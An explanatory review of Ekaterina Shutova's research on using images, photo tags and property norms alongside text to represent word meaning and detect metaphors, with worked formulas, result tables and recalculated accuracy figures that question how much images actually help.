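# Ekaterina Shutova's work on visual features, metaphor and word meaning

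## Why images might help a computer model of meaning

Ekaterina Shutova is a computational linguist at the University of Amsterdam who studies metaphor and how computers can represent what words mean. She completed her doctorate at Cambridge in 2011 and was working there in 2016 when she published *Black Holes and White Rabbits* with Douwe Kiela and Jean Maillard, colleagues in the same laboratory. The paper presented the first method to use pictures as well as text to find metaphors. In 2017 she published two papers with Luana Bulat and Stephen Clark, one on metaphor and one comparing models of meaning with brain activity.

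This work is part of research on grounding, which means tying the meaning of words to perception or action as well as to other words. A modality is a kind of input, such as text or images, and a multimodal model uses more than one modality to represent meaning.

Three claims often appear together in this literature, but they need different evidence. The first is that human concepts are grounded in perception. The second is that visual data improves a model's performance. The third, and most ambitious, is that a model with visual data represents meaning more as people do. Any of these could be true without the others. Images might raise a test score merely by providing a second, noisy source of information that the text already supplies, which would not be evidence about how human minds work. Or human concepts might depend heavily on sight, while photographs from a search engine are a poor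 substitute for seeing.

### Word meaning from text alone

Words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *Multimodal Distributional Semantics* (Bruni, Tran and Baroni, 2014) gives the example of *car* and *automobile*, which both tend to occur near *street*, *gas* and *driver*. A program can therefore count the words that appear around each target word in a large collection of text and use the counts to represent that word's meaning.

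Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge's *Natural Language Processing* course contain a handy example, with counts of the verbs that take *game* and *politics* as their object. *Play* occurs 1,170 times with *game* and 30 times with *politics*. For *dominate* the counts are 20 and 31. Keeping only those two verbs, the vector for *game* is (1170, 20) and the vector for *politics* is (30, 31). Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

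cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Here that gives (1170 × 30 + 20 × 31) / (1170.2 × 43.1), or about 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Dividing by length keeps raw frequency from dominating the comparison, since *game* is by far the more common object in this sample. Real models use thousands of context words and usually give less weight to pairings that would be expected by chance.

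Shutova's group used a newer technique called skip-gram, which learns its numbers instead of counting. Every word gets a short vector, an embedding, and training adjusts the entries until each word's vector predicts its neighbours well. The predicted probability of finding context word *c* near word *w* is

p(c | w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ_c′ exp(v_c′ · v_w)

where v_c and v_w are the two words' vectors and the sum runs over all possible context words. Raising the probability of a true neighbour pulls its vector into line with that of *w*, so words that share neighbours end up close together.

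People play games and they also play politics, so what the vectors for the two nouns have in common is partly metaphorical. Shutova pointed out in 2010 that metaphorical uses make up a large portion of the contexts in which abstract nouns occur, and she used this to discover new metaphors. But in a text-only model, a familiar metaphor presumably also makes the vectors for its two halves more similar, which weakens the contrast that a metaphor detector relies on.

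### Metaphor and concreteness

In *Metaphors We Live By*, Lakoff and Johnson (1980) argued that most ordinary concepts are metaphorical. Their evidence was mainly linguistic. English speakers, for example, systematically describe arguments in the vocabulary of war. Shutova's usual example is politics described as machinery. People speak of the turning wheels of a regime, of rebuilding the campaign machinery and of mending foreign policy, and in her talk *Modelling metaphor with linguistic and visual features* she added "a well-oiled political machine". Machinery is the source domain, the area the imagery comes from, and politics is the target domain, the area it describes. On Lakoff and Johnson's account, speakers who map machinery onto politics also carry over inferences about machines, so they come to reason about governments as things that run, break and can be mended.

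Turney, Neuman and colleagues (2011), in *Literal and Metaphorical Sense Identification through Concrete and Abstract Context*, used this kind of theory to derive a measurable test for metaphor, which the theory itself does not provide. If metaphors describe abstract things in concrete terms, then a concrete word in abstract surroundings is probably metaphorical. On their scale from 0 (highly concrete) to 1 (highly abstract), *plane* scores 0.36 and *argument* 0.65, and *shot down* is literal when applied to a plane but metaphorical when applied to an argument. Similarly, *dark* is literal in *dark glasses* but metaphorical in *dark mood*. The rule has exceptions when applied to the noun alone. *Bad mood* is literal although *mood* is abstract, because *bad* is abstract too.

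Many systems took their concreteness ratings from the MRC Psycholinguistic Database, in which human subjects had rated some 4,300 words. Shutova and colleagues criticise this reliance on hand-made resources and include Turney's system in the criticism. This is only partly fair, because Turney and colleagues computed their own ratings from text, using half of the human ratings to pick forty reference words, twenty concrete ones such as *donut* and *antlers* and twenty abstract ones such as *sense* and *improbable*. They then scored 114,501 terms by how much closer each term's text-based vector lay to those of the abstract words than to those of the concrete ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the half of the human ratings they had held back.

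The system used only the noun's rating and matched human judges' labels for a hundred adjective–noun phrases 79% of the time. Always guessing the more common label would have matched them 55% of the time.

Most later results in this field come as F-scores. Suppose a test set has 20 phrases, 10 of them metaphorical, and a program flags 12 phrases as metaphors, 9 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, is 9/12, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the real metaphors that it flagged, is 9/10, or 0.90. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

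F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

A program that flags all 20 phrases as metaphors has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, which gives an F-score of 0.67. An F-score in the 0.60s on a test set that is half metaphors is therefore close to what a program would get by flagging every phrase.

### The argument for adding images

The argument for using images is that human concepts rest partly on perception, which text records incompletely, and images can supply some of what is missing. Images should help with metaphor more than with most tasks, because metaphor carries imagery from one domain to another.

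Shutova and colleagues cite the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou for the step about human concepts. In *Grounded cognition* (2008) he rejected the view that thinking is computation on amodal symbols, meaning symbols independent of the brain's systems for perception and action. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) illustrates his alternative with a dog. When someone meets a dog, memory stores traces of seeing it, touching it and reacting to it. Thinking about dogs later means partly replaying those traces. Bruni and colleagues list experiments that support this account. Reading the verb *kick* activates brain areas that control the foot. People asked to adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey overshoot towards blue, as if correcting for a yellow that is no longer there.

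Still, psychologists disagree about how much this proves, because activity in the brain's foot area during reading is consistent with two views. Some hold that such simulation is central to having a concept. Others hold that concepts depend mainly on amodal symbols, which aren't tied to any of the senses, and that simulation is peripheral.

Text is said to be incomplete because hardly anyone bothers to write that bananas are yellow. Bruni, Boleda and colleagues (2012) tested this claim in *Distributional Semantics in Technicolor*. They built text vectors from about 2.7 billion words and image vectors from 100,000 pictures that players of an online game had tagged with words. For each of 52 nouns with an obvious colour, such as *crow* or *parsley*, they checked which of eleven colour words had the nearest vector. They also tested whether the models gave a higher cosine to literal colour phrases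 (*white towel*) than to non-literal ones (*white wine*, *green future*). The table gives representative results. Its first column of figures shows the models' correlation with human ratings of how related two words are.

| Model | Correlation with human relatedness ratings | Nouns with the right colour ranked first (of 52) | Literal minus non-literal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2-word window | 0.66 | 13 | 0.49 |
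| Text, 20-word window | 0.62 | 11 | 0.53 |
| Images, colour only | 0.41 | 27 | 0.25 |
| Images, local shape and colour | 0.44 | 15 | 0.57 |
| Text (20-word window) plus local shape and colour | 0.68 | 17 | 0.73 |
| Tags on the same image, no pixels | 0.66 | 37 | 0.29 |

The text models did badly on colour, and a crude colour detector did twice as well, so images can supply something that ordinary text lacks. But the best model on this task, in the last row, used no visual features, only a record of which images people had tagged with which words. People can easily put a crow's colour into words, but they seldom do unless someone shows them a crow and asks for a label.

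The final column covers figurative language. Every image model separated literal from non-literal phrases to a statistically significant degree, and text and images together did it best. Two other text models, one based on whole documents and one on grammatical relations, failed to do so, as did a second tag-based model. In their survey *Multimodal Grounding for Language Processing*, Beinborn, Botschen and Gurevych (2018) report that Bruni's multimodal models could not make this distinction, but the original figures contradict this.

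Results also varied by colour. Text and image models both worked for *black* and *green*, whose non-literal uses cluster around race and ecology. Only the image models worked for *blue* and *red*, and neither kind worked for *white*. The scores of the best text model and the best image model were essentially uncorrelated, which suggests that the two models captured different information.

This supports the argument about metaphor somewhat, but many of the non-literal phrases, such as *red meat* and *blue shark*, are names for types of thing and involve no mapping between domains of the sort Lakoff and Johnson had in mind. Shutova and colleagues link images to metaphor in particular through a looser idea, stated in a single sentence: metaphor carries imagery from one domain to another, so visual information should be especially relevant. But the machinery metaphor mainly brings to politics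 the thought that things break and can be mended, which a photograph of a machine doesn't show. "Imagery" in the theory of metaphor includes much that a camera cannot record, so whether pictures help has to be tested by experiment.

### Whether text already holds the information

The most serious objection is to the claim that text is incomplete. People talk about what they perceive. More dogs are brown than pink, so people write about brown dogs more often, and a model trained on enough text should pick that up. People blind from birth can have an excellent knowledge of colour words, and much of it must come from language.

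Bruni and colleagues credit this objection to a 2011 article by the cognitive scientist Max Louwerse. Shutova and colleagues cite the same article, alongside Barsalou, as support for grounding. Both citations have some basis, because Louwerse's symbol interdependency hypothesis holds that cognition is both symbolic and embodied. He restates it in *Knowing the Meaning of a Word by the Linguistic and Perceptual Company* (2018), arguing that language encodes perceptual information and that people rely on the statistics of language when they think. In Louwerse and Connell's (2011) account, linguistic associations dominate when people process meaning shallowly, and perceptual simulation dominates when they process it deeply. Louwerse's work therefore supports the view that human concepts rest partly on perception, but it is weak support for the view that a model needs pictures to capture that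 perceptual basis, since on his account much of the perceptual information is already in the text.

Later work gives some support to both sides. Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues (2022) point to studies in which embeddings trained only on text reproduced the geographical locations of cities and the relations between colours. But Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared large language models with human ratings of about 4,400 concepts, and the models without grounding fell short on features tied to the senses and to movement. These models learned from far more text than Bruni had in 2012, so more text alone does not seem to close the gap.

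A better score for a multimodal model is harder to interpret if images may duplicate what text already provides. Beinborn and colleagues note that, if Louwerse is right, the advantage of such models would come mainly from recording the same information twice and so more reliably. That would be a good reason to use images in an engineering project, but weak evidence that the model had come closer to human meaning.

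The objection is especially strong for metaphor. Turney's hypothesis requires only a measure of how concrete a word is, and text vectors already predicted human concreteness ratings with a correlation of 0.81. If pictures improve a metaphor detector, they must therefore provide either a better measure of concreteness or other perceptual information relevant to metaphor. Shutova and colleagues claimed that pictures provide both.

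## The 2016 experiment on identifying metaphors with images

Shutova and colleagues tested this claim on two-word phrases. Their program takes a verb and a noun (*blur*, *distinction*) or an adjective and a noun (*foggy*, *brain*), without the surrounding sentence, and labels the pair literal or metaphorical.

### How the method scores a phrase

To learn vectors from text, they ran skip-gram over a 2015 copy of Wikipedia in two passes. The first pass learned a vector of 100 numbers for each word that occurred at least 100 times. The second pass treated each phrase, such as *white rabbit*, as a single word and learned a vector for it while holding the vectors of the surrounding words fixed. The phrase and word vectors therefore share one space, so a program can subtract one from the other.

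Shutova and colleagues took up to ten results from Google Images for each word and each phrase. They ran these through a neural network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For each image, they kept the 4,096 numbers from the layer just before the one that outputs a category. These numbers summarise what the network has detected in the image. They averaged them across the images for each word or phrase to get its image vector.

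The simpler of their two measures, the word measure, is the cosine between the two words' vectors, cos(word₁, word₂). It should be fairly high for *cold beer*, where both words belong to the same domain, and lower for *juicy scandal*, where *juicy* comes from the source domain and *scandal* from the target domain.

The phrase measure also uses the vector for the whole phrase:

cos(phrase − word₁, word₂)

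If a phrase means no more than its parts, subtracting the adjective's vector from the phrase's vector should leave something close to the noun's vector. In an invented two-dimensional example, *white* and *black* are both (1, 0), and *rabbit* and *hole* are both (0, 1). A white rabbit is both white and a rabbit, so the phrase gets the vector (0.8, 0.9). Subtracting *white* leaves (−0.2, 0.9), whose cosine with *rabbit* is 0.9/0.92, or 0.98. A black hole in space is hardly a hole, so it gets (0.3, 0.1). Subtracting *black* leaves (−0.7, 0.1), whose cosine with *hole* is 0.1/0.71, or 0.14. A low score again suggests a metaphor.

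Shutova and her colleagues used two cut-offs to turn scores into labels, one for verbs and one for adjectives. They chose each cut-off on a separate set of 80 labelled pairs, half of them metaphors, by taking the value that labelled the most pairs correctly. No other part of the method was trained on labelled metaphors.

Shutova and colleagues combined text and images in two ways. Middle fusion scales the text vector and the image vector to length 1, joins them end to end and computes one score from the result. Late fusion computes separate text and image scores and averages them. Their most successful version, MIXLATE, uses late fusion to average the word measure from text with the phrase measure from images.

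### The test phrases

The verb pairs come from a collection that Saif Mohammad, Shutova and Peter Turney built from example sentences in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Ten crowdworkers judged each of 1,639 sentences, and the collection keeps the verbs on which at least 70% of them agreed. Pairing the verbs with their subjects or objects gave 647 pairs. After removing the 80 pairs used to set the cut-off, Shutova and colleagues had 567 left for testing, 276 of them metaphorical. Many verbs appear in both literal and metaphorical pairs, such as *boost voltage* and *boost economy*, so a program can't succeed by learning which verbs are usually metaphorical. However, the crowdworkers saw whole sentences, and a pair such as *bounce people* is hard to judge without one.

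For adjectives they used a test set labelled by five native speakers, from Tsvetkov, Boytsov and colleagues' *Metaphor Detection with Cross-Lingual Model Transfer* (2014). Half the pairs are metaphors, and again the same word can occur in both halves (*foggy brain*, *foggy night*). Shutova and colleagues say the set has 222 pairs, but Tsvetkov and colleagues give 200 for the adjectives and 222 for a separate set of verbs, so 222 is probably a mistake.

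### The scores

The table gives the F-scores. The last row, which is not from the paper, is the F-score a program would get by calling every pair a metaphor.

| Method | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Text, word measure | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Text, phrase measure | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Images, word measure | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Images, phrase measure | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Middle fusion, word measure | 0.68 | 0.70 |
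| Middle fusion, phrase measure | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Late fusion, word measure | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Late fusion, phrase measure | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| MIXLATE (text word measure, image phrase measure) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Every pair called a metaphor | 0.65 | 0.67 |

MIXLATE scores 0.04 higher than the best text-only method for verbs and 0.03 higher for adjectives, and Shutova and colleagues conclude that visual features are useful for both.

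They also suggest two reasons why images are less informative for verbs. The first reason is that people find it harder to judge how concrete a verb is than a noun or adjective, so pictures may capture concreteness less accurately for verbs. Perceptual properties in general may also matter less to verbs, whose meanings depend partly on movement. The second reason is that they used still pictures, which show many actions poorly, and they expected video to do better. These suggestions are reasonable, but they fit the image-only scores (0.66 for verbs against 0.73 for adjectives) better than the combined scores, where verbs gained slightly more than adjectives.

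Tsvetkov and colleagues had reported a higher F-score of 0.85 on the adjectives. Their system used word vectors and two hand-made resources. One was WordNet's broad categories of meaning, and the other was human ratings of how abstract and how easy to picture words are, which they extended to a larger vocabulary. They trained it on 1,768 labelled pairs. Shutova and colleagues describe their own 0.79 as a little lower but encouraging for a method that uses so few resources.

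The comparison favours Shutova and colleagues more than they realised. The 0.85 comes from what Tsvetkov and colleagues call an oracle experiment, in which they picked the cut-off that gave the best result on the test set. With an ordinary balanced cut-off, their system scored 0.76. Shutova and colleagues set their cut-off on separate data, so 0.76 is the fairer figure to compare with their 0.79.

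### Whether the images made the difference

The evidence that images help identify metaphors is weaker than it looks from the F-scores. The calculations below are not in the paper. They use its published precision and recall, which are given to only two decimal places, so the last digit of each result is uncertain.

Accuracy is the share of all pairs that a program labels correctly, so unlike an F-score, it counts correctly labelled literal pairs. It can be calculated from precision, recall and the numbers of metaphorical and literal pairs in the test set. For verbs, the test set has 567 pairs, of which 276 are metaphors. The best text-only method has a recall of 0.76, so it finds about 210 of the metaphors. Its precision is 0.67, so it must have flagged about 313 pairs as metaphors, of which about 103 were literal. That leaves about 188 literal pairs with the right label, so the accuracy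 is (210 + 188)/567, or about 0.70.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs: text, word measure | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Verbs: images, phrase measure | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Verbs: MIXLATE | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Adjectives: text, word measure | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Adjectives: images, phrase measure | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Adjectives: MIXLATE | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

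On this measure, the advantage of adding images disappears. MIXLATE finds about 30 more verb metaphors than the text-only method, but it also raises about 26 more false alarms. For adjectives it is slightly less accurate. Most of the improvement in F-score comes from flagging phrases as metaphors more readily, which may be useful in some applications but isn't better discrimination. Moving the cut-off of a text-only program can also make it flag metaphors more readily. Shutova and colleagues say they saw similar trends when they chose the cut-offs by F-score instead of accuracy. This counts in their favour, although they don't give the figures.

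The images carry some information. With images alone, the program labels about 65% of adjective pairs and 60% of verb pairs correctly, compared with 50% and 51% for always giving the more common answer. These results don't show whether images add anything to text.

The fusion results make that doubtful. When Shutova and colleagues used the same measure for both modalities, combining them never beat the better modality on its own. For example, averaging the word measure from text with the word measure from images lowered the score for adjectives from 0.76 to 0.70. Only MIXLATE improved on text, but it adds both images and the phrase measure. A version that averaged the word and phrase measures from text alone would help separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such version, nor any test of statistical significance.

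They would presumably reply that a text-only mixture was unlikely to help because the phrase measure works badly on text. That may be right, but the figures for the phrase measure on text are odd. For verbs, they report a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.38. A program that found 94% of the 276 metaphors would have a precision of at least 0.47, even if it wrongly flagged every literal pair. The adjective figures (0.96 and 0.43) are impossible on a balanced test set for the same reason. Perhaps these rows cover only the phrases that occur in Wikipedia, with fewer metaphors among them. Whatever the cause, the figures are a poor basis for ruling out a text-only mixture.

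There is a smaller puzzle in the fusion rows. For the word measure, middle and late fusion should be identical. If t and v are text and image vectors of length 1, the joined vectors have length √2, and their cosine is

(t₁ · t₂ + v₁ · v₂) / 2

This is the same average that late fusion takes. But the published scores for verbs are 0.68 and 0.65, so the two programs must have differed in some other detail, perhaps in how they scaled the scores. The resulting difference of 0.03 is about as large as the improvement attributed to images.

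It is also unclear how purely visual the image vectors are. Shutova and colleagues suggest that the phrase measure works better on pictures because pictures are free of linguistic convention. But a search engine finds pictures largely through the words that accompany them on web pages. A search for *black hole* returns astronomy pictures because people use that phrase for an astronomical object, and it would return them even if the object looked exactly like an ordinary hole that was black. The image vectors therefore partly reflect how people use the phrase.

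Still, the method needs only 80 labelled examples and no hand-made resources apart from the labelled photographs used to train the image network. The cut-off for MIXLATE was also stable. When Shutova and colleagues set it again on growing portions of a larger set, starting with about 170 pairs, its standard deviation was only 0.03. On 1,688 further adjective pairs from Tsvetkov's training data, MIXLATE again outperformed both text alone and images alone. Its F-score was 0.71, compared with 0.67 for labelling every pair a metaphor. Shutova and colleagues attribute the drop from the original test set to less consistent labels. The repeated ordering makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke of a small test set, but it doesn't separate the effect of images from the effect of mixing measures.

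### A trained network without pictures

A year later, Shutova and Kiela returned to the same phrases with Rei, Bulat and colleagues in *Grasping the Finer Point* (2017). They still compared two words, but let a neural network learn how to compare them.

In *cure crime*, the verb should affect how one reads the noun. The network therefore uses the first word's vector, x₁, to compute a filter, and multiplies the second word's vector by it entry by entry:

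g = σ(W x₁),  x̃₂ = g ⊙ x₂

Here W is a table of learned weights, σ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The filter effectively removes the entries of the noun's vector that it sets near 0. The network then maps both words' vectors into a new space, again with learned weights, and multiplies the results entry by entry. It learns a weight for each of these products, whereas an ordinary cosine of unit vectors would just add them up.

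It used 100-dimensional skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia and vectors that predict which properties people would list for a word, such as having fur or being round. It didn't use images. On the adjective test set, the F-score was 0.801 with skip-gram input, 0.806 with property input and 0.811 with both, all slightly above MIXLATE's 0.79. Accuracy differed much more, at 82% with skip-gram input alone and roughly 74% for MIXLATE.

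So a text-only system outperformed the one with pictures, but it also had far more labelled data, with 1,336 training pairs instead of 80. When Rei and colleagues added phrases from another collection, which has 8,592 phrases but only 23 adjectives, the F-score rose to 0.883. Labelled examples can evidently more than make up for the lack of pictures. Rei and colleagues didn't try image vectors in this network, so we don't know whether pictures would have helped it too.

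Verbs were harder, with a best F-score of 0.742 from skip-gram alone. Adding the property vectors lowered the score, as one might expect, since they came from data collected about nouns. The 0.742 is close to MIXLATE's 0.75, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Rei and colleagues tested on each tenth of the 647 pairs in turn, training on the rest, while the 2016 experiment used a single split.

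### Metaphors made partly by an image

In all these experiments the metaphor is in the words, as in *foggy brain*, and the photographs from Google only represent what the words mean. In a cartoon or an advertisement, the image itself can be part of the metaphor. *Towards Multimodal Metaphor Understanding* (2025) lists Shutova and colleagues among the builders of multimodal metaphor datasets, but the labels in the 2016 experiment belong to pairs of words, and nobody had to interpret an image to assign them.

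Shutova's later work deals with metaphors that depend on an image. *Hummus* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), on which she is the senior author, uses 1,000 pairings of a cartoon with a caption from the New Yorker's caption contest. In one, a car has crashed into the bedroom of a couple sitting in bed, and the caption compares their sex life to a train wreck. The picture and the words each supply part of the metaphor of love as a journey. A linguist found 580 pairings whose humour involves such a metaphor and 365 without one, and discarded 55 as too unclear. As a check, the team ran a text-only metaphor detector on the captions. It did little better than guessing, with an F-score of 0.54, so these metaphors are hard to detect from the captions alone.

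They then tested nine models that accept both images and text, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and several versions of Qwen. Their main measure averages the F-scores for metaphorical and literal items, so a model can't score well by answering yes to everything. This mattered because all nine models leaned towards yes. GPT-4 Turbo had the best average, 0.56, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. A second human expert independently labelled 300 of the items and scored 0.73 when measured against the first expert's labels. The task is therefore partly a matter of judgement, but the models fell well short of the agreement between the two experts.

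Tong and colleagues also replaced each cartoon with a short written description of the scene and ran three of the models again. The results hardly changed, except for GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers. The pictures seem to have given the models little information beyond what a short description could provide. One cartoon shows an alien spaceship in the form of a vacuum cleaner, with a caption about life being unable to exist in a vacuum. When prompted to name the metaphor, eight of the nine models produced "life is a vacuum", which draws on the caption but leaves out the spaceship.

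More recent models still make many errors on this kind of task, at least on hard examples. For *M3R-Bench*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 advertisements and social media posts in Chinese and English. A model has to say whether each contains a metaphor, name the target and the source, and judge the sentiment. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, correctly judged whether a metaphor was present 59.3% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering yes. It got all four answers right for 18.4% of the items, or 23.0% with more detailed instructions. These scores understate how well the models would do on ordinary advertisements, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept the items on which five leading models, including GPT-5.5, disagreed.

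Training on the task helped a lot. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, got all four answers right for 37.9% of the items after learning from 8,989 worked examples. Jiang and colleagues examined 100 of GPT-4o's errors and found that the most common cause, in 43 cases, was relying on slogans and other promotional wording and ignoring what the picture showed.

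## Other ways to link words with perception

The 2016 experiment gave each word a vector computed from photographs. Shutova also worked on two designs that use no pixels. One relies on the tags people attach to their photographs, and the other on the properties people list when asked what things are like. Later she studied large models that take in images and text together. All of this work is described with terms such as "visual" or "grounded", but the designs differ greatly in what perceptual information they use and where it enters the model.

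### Tags on photos and videos

In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English text, the most frequent objects of the verb *cut* are *cost* and *price*. Shutova, Tandon and de Melo (2015), in *Perceptually grounded selectional preferences*, used this example to argue that text gives a skewed picture of a verb's selectional preferences, meaning the kinds of noun it normally goes with. They expected photographs to correct the skew, because the cutting that people photograph is physical.

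Their visual data were the tags on 99.3 million images and 0.7 million videos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Tags come as an unordered set of words, so a program first worked out which were verbs and which were nouns by choosing the dictionary senses that fitted together best. It then counted how often each verb shared an image or video with each noun. Shutova and her co-authors combined these counts with counts from text by taking a weighted average:

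p(c | v) = λ p_text(c | v) + (1 − λ) p_tags(c | v)

Here v is a verb, c is a class of similar nouns and λ is the weight given to text. For *cut*, the top class from text contained *expenditure*, *cost* and *budget*, while the top class from tags contained *hair*, *skirt* and *trousers*.

Shutova and colleagues tested the result against 27 people's ratings of how plausible verb–object pairs were. For 90 pairs that occur in the corpus, such as *divert attention*, text alone had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, and a mixture of 90% text and 10% tags had 0.55. For 90 pairs that do not occur in the corpus, the same mixture lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.34. Tags alone did badly on both sets (0.18 and 0.12), and on the first set any mixture with 40% tags or more did worse than text alone. The gain on the first set is slightly overstated, because they chose the best weight using the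 test pairs themselves.

They also put the mixture into Shutova's earlier system for paraphrasing metaphors, which turns *leaked report* into *disclosed report*. On 52 metaphors, a measure of how high the system ranked the correct paraphrases rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

### Learning the roles in a scene

Two years later, in *Semantic Frames and Visual Scenes*, Shutova, Wundsam and Yannakoudakis (2017) used the same tags to try to learn the roles in semantic frames automatically. The linguist Charles Fillmore had proposed that people understand a verb by calling up a whole scene, or frame. *Buy* and *sell*, for example, both call up a scene with four roles: a buyer, a seller, goods and money. FrameNet, a database that linguists compiled by hand, lists the roles in each frame, but it leaves many words out.

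They first grouped the 2,000 most frequent nouns in the British National Corpus by the verbs that take them as subject or object. One cluster contains *potato*, *cake* and *bread*, and another contains *infection*, *virus* and *cancer*. Each cluster stands for a possible role. This step used only text because tags had caused a problem in the 2015 study. Clusters built from tags had put *pilot*, *aircraft* and *airport* together because they appear in the same pictures, even though a pilot and an airport play different roles in a flight.

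The tags came in at the second step, which measures how strongly each verb goes with each cluster. The measure, selectional association, comes from the computational linguist Philip Resnik:

A(v, c) = (1 / S(v)) × p(c | v) log [p(c | v) / p(c)]

S(v) = Σ_c p(c | v) log [p(c | v) / p(c)]

p(c) is the share of all nouns that belong to cluster c, and p(c | v) is its share among the nouns that occur with the verb v. Suppose that weapons make up 2% of all nouns but 10% of those tagged alongside *kill*. Using natural logarithms, their term is 0.10 × log 5, or 0.16. If people make up 30% of all nouns and 33% of those with *kill*, their term is only 0.33 × log 1.1, or 0.03. The measure therefore favours clusters that are distinctive of the verb over clusters that are merely common. Dividing by S(v) makes a verb's scores add up to 1.

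For the real *kill*, the highest-scoring cluster contained outcomes such as *death* and *destruction* (0.180), followed by people (0.141), crimes (0.128) and a cluster with *weapon*, *knife* and *sword* (0.113). *Motive* scored lower (0.020). The text model in the 2015 study mainly listed those who get killed, including soldiers, relatives and animals, so the tags cover more of the scene. However, the clustering causes some errors by putting *killer* and *victim* in the same cluster and grouping the weapons with *ankle* and *wrist*.

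To evaluate the method, Shutova and colleagues took 25 concrete verbs, such as *throw*, and 25 abstract ones, such as *trust*, and manually compared the ten highest-scoring clusters for each verb with FrameNet. Precision is the share of these clusters that match a role FrameNet lists for the verb, and recall is the share of the core roles in the verb's frame that appear among the ten clusters. The text-only system used the same clusters but took its verb–noun counts from the British National Corpus.

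| Verbs | Tags: precision | Tags: recall | Text: precision | Text: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 25 concrete | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 25 abstract | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

They conclude that the visual model outperforms the text-only one, but the overall difference is tiny. Each system produced 500 pairings of a verb with a cluster, so a precision of 0.74 instead of 0.72 means about ten more correct pairings. The split between concrete and abstract verbs is more interesting. With tags, the system got about 22 more pairings right out of 250 for concrete verbs and about 15 fewer for abstract verbs, as one would expect if tags record physical scenes well and abstract ones badly.

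One of the text model's typical errors was to give *eat* a cluster of diseases as one of its roles. This reflects a figurative use of the verb that doesn't belong in FrameNet's frame for eating. Familiar metaphors in text can also blur the contrast that a metaphor detector needs, and tags contain fewer of them.

But it's a stretch to call the model visual, because the tags are words that people typed and the system uses no pixels. Its link to perception is the photographer, who saw a scene and chose the tags. Such tags can be valuable, and in Bruni's colour experiment they beat every model that used pixels, even on their own. They also have their own biases. Relative to other verbs, *drink* is more than eleven times as common in the Flickr tags as in the corpus.

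The advantage with concrete verbs may be due as much to counting a wider range of nouns as to anything visual. The tag system counted every noun attached to the same picture. The text system counted a noun only if it was the verb's subject or object, so it ignored a knife mentioned elsewhere in a sentence about a killing. A text system that counted every noun in the sentence might also have found more of the instruments and locations, but Shutova and her co-authors didn't test one.

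### Properties that people list

Psychologists collect perceptual knowledge more directly, by asking people for it. Ken McRae and colleagues showed each of 541 concrete concepts to 30 people, who listed its properties. For *shoes*, 15 people mentioned heels and 13 mentioned laces. These lists, called property norms, cover 2,526 different properties. A concept's property vector records how many people named each property, and nearly all its entries are 0.

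Bulat, Clark and Shutova (2017), in *Modelling metaphor with attribute-based semantics*, used such vectors to identify metaphors. The obstacle is that the norms cover only 541 concrete nouns, and metaphors are full of words like *liberal* and *shallow*. Bulat and her co-authors therefore trained a regression to predict a word's property vector from its text vector, a technique known as a cross-modal map. If the text vectors of *dog* and *cat* are similar and people say that both have fur, the regression will predict fur for *tiger* as well, provided its text vector lies nearby. The regression is linear, so the score for each property is a weighted sum of the 100 numbers t₁ to t₁₀₀ in the text vector:

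score = a₀ + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + a₁₀₀t₁₀₀

The weights a₀ to a₁₀₀ differ from property to property, and the regression learns them from the 541 concepts.

They then trained a classifier on Tsvetkov's 1,768 labelled adjective–noun pairs, using the adjective's vector joined to the noun's as input. They tried the skip-gram vectors from the 2016 experiment and a set of count-based vectors, each with and without the conversion to properties. The table gives the results on the test set of 100 metaphorical and 100 literal pairs. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the precision and recall.

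| Vectors | Precision | Recall | F-score | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Skip-gram, converted to properties | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Count-based | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Count-based, converted to properties | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With skip-gram vectors, the conversion helped the program find six more metaphors without raising more false alarms. With count-based vectors, it helped the program find 13 more but also raised about 17 more false alarms, so the F-score rose while accuracy fell. The evidence in favour of properties is therefore only the six extra metaphors found with skip-gram vectors.

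The F-score of 0.77 is slightly below the 0.79 of the 2016 method with pictures, but the scores aren't strictly comparable. The classifier learned from far more labelled pairs, and the two papers give different sizes for the test set.

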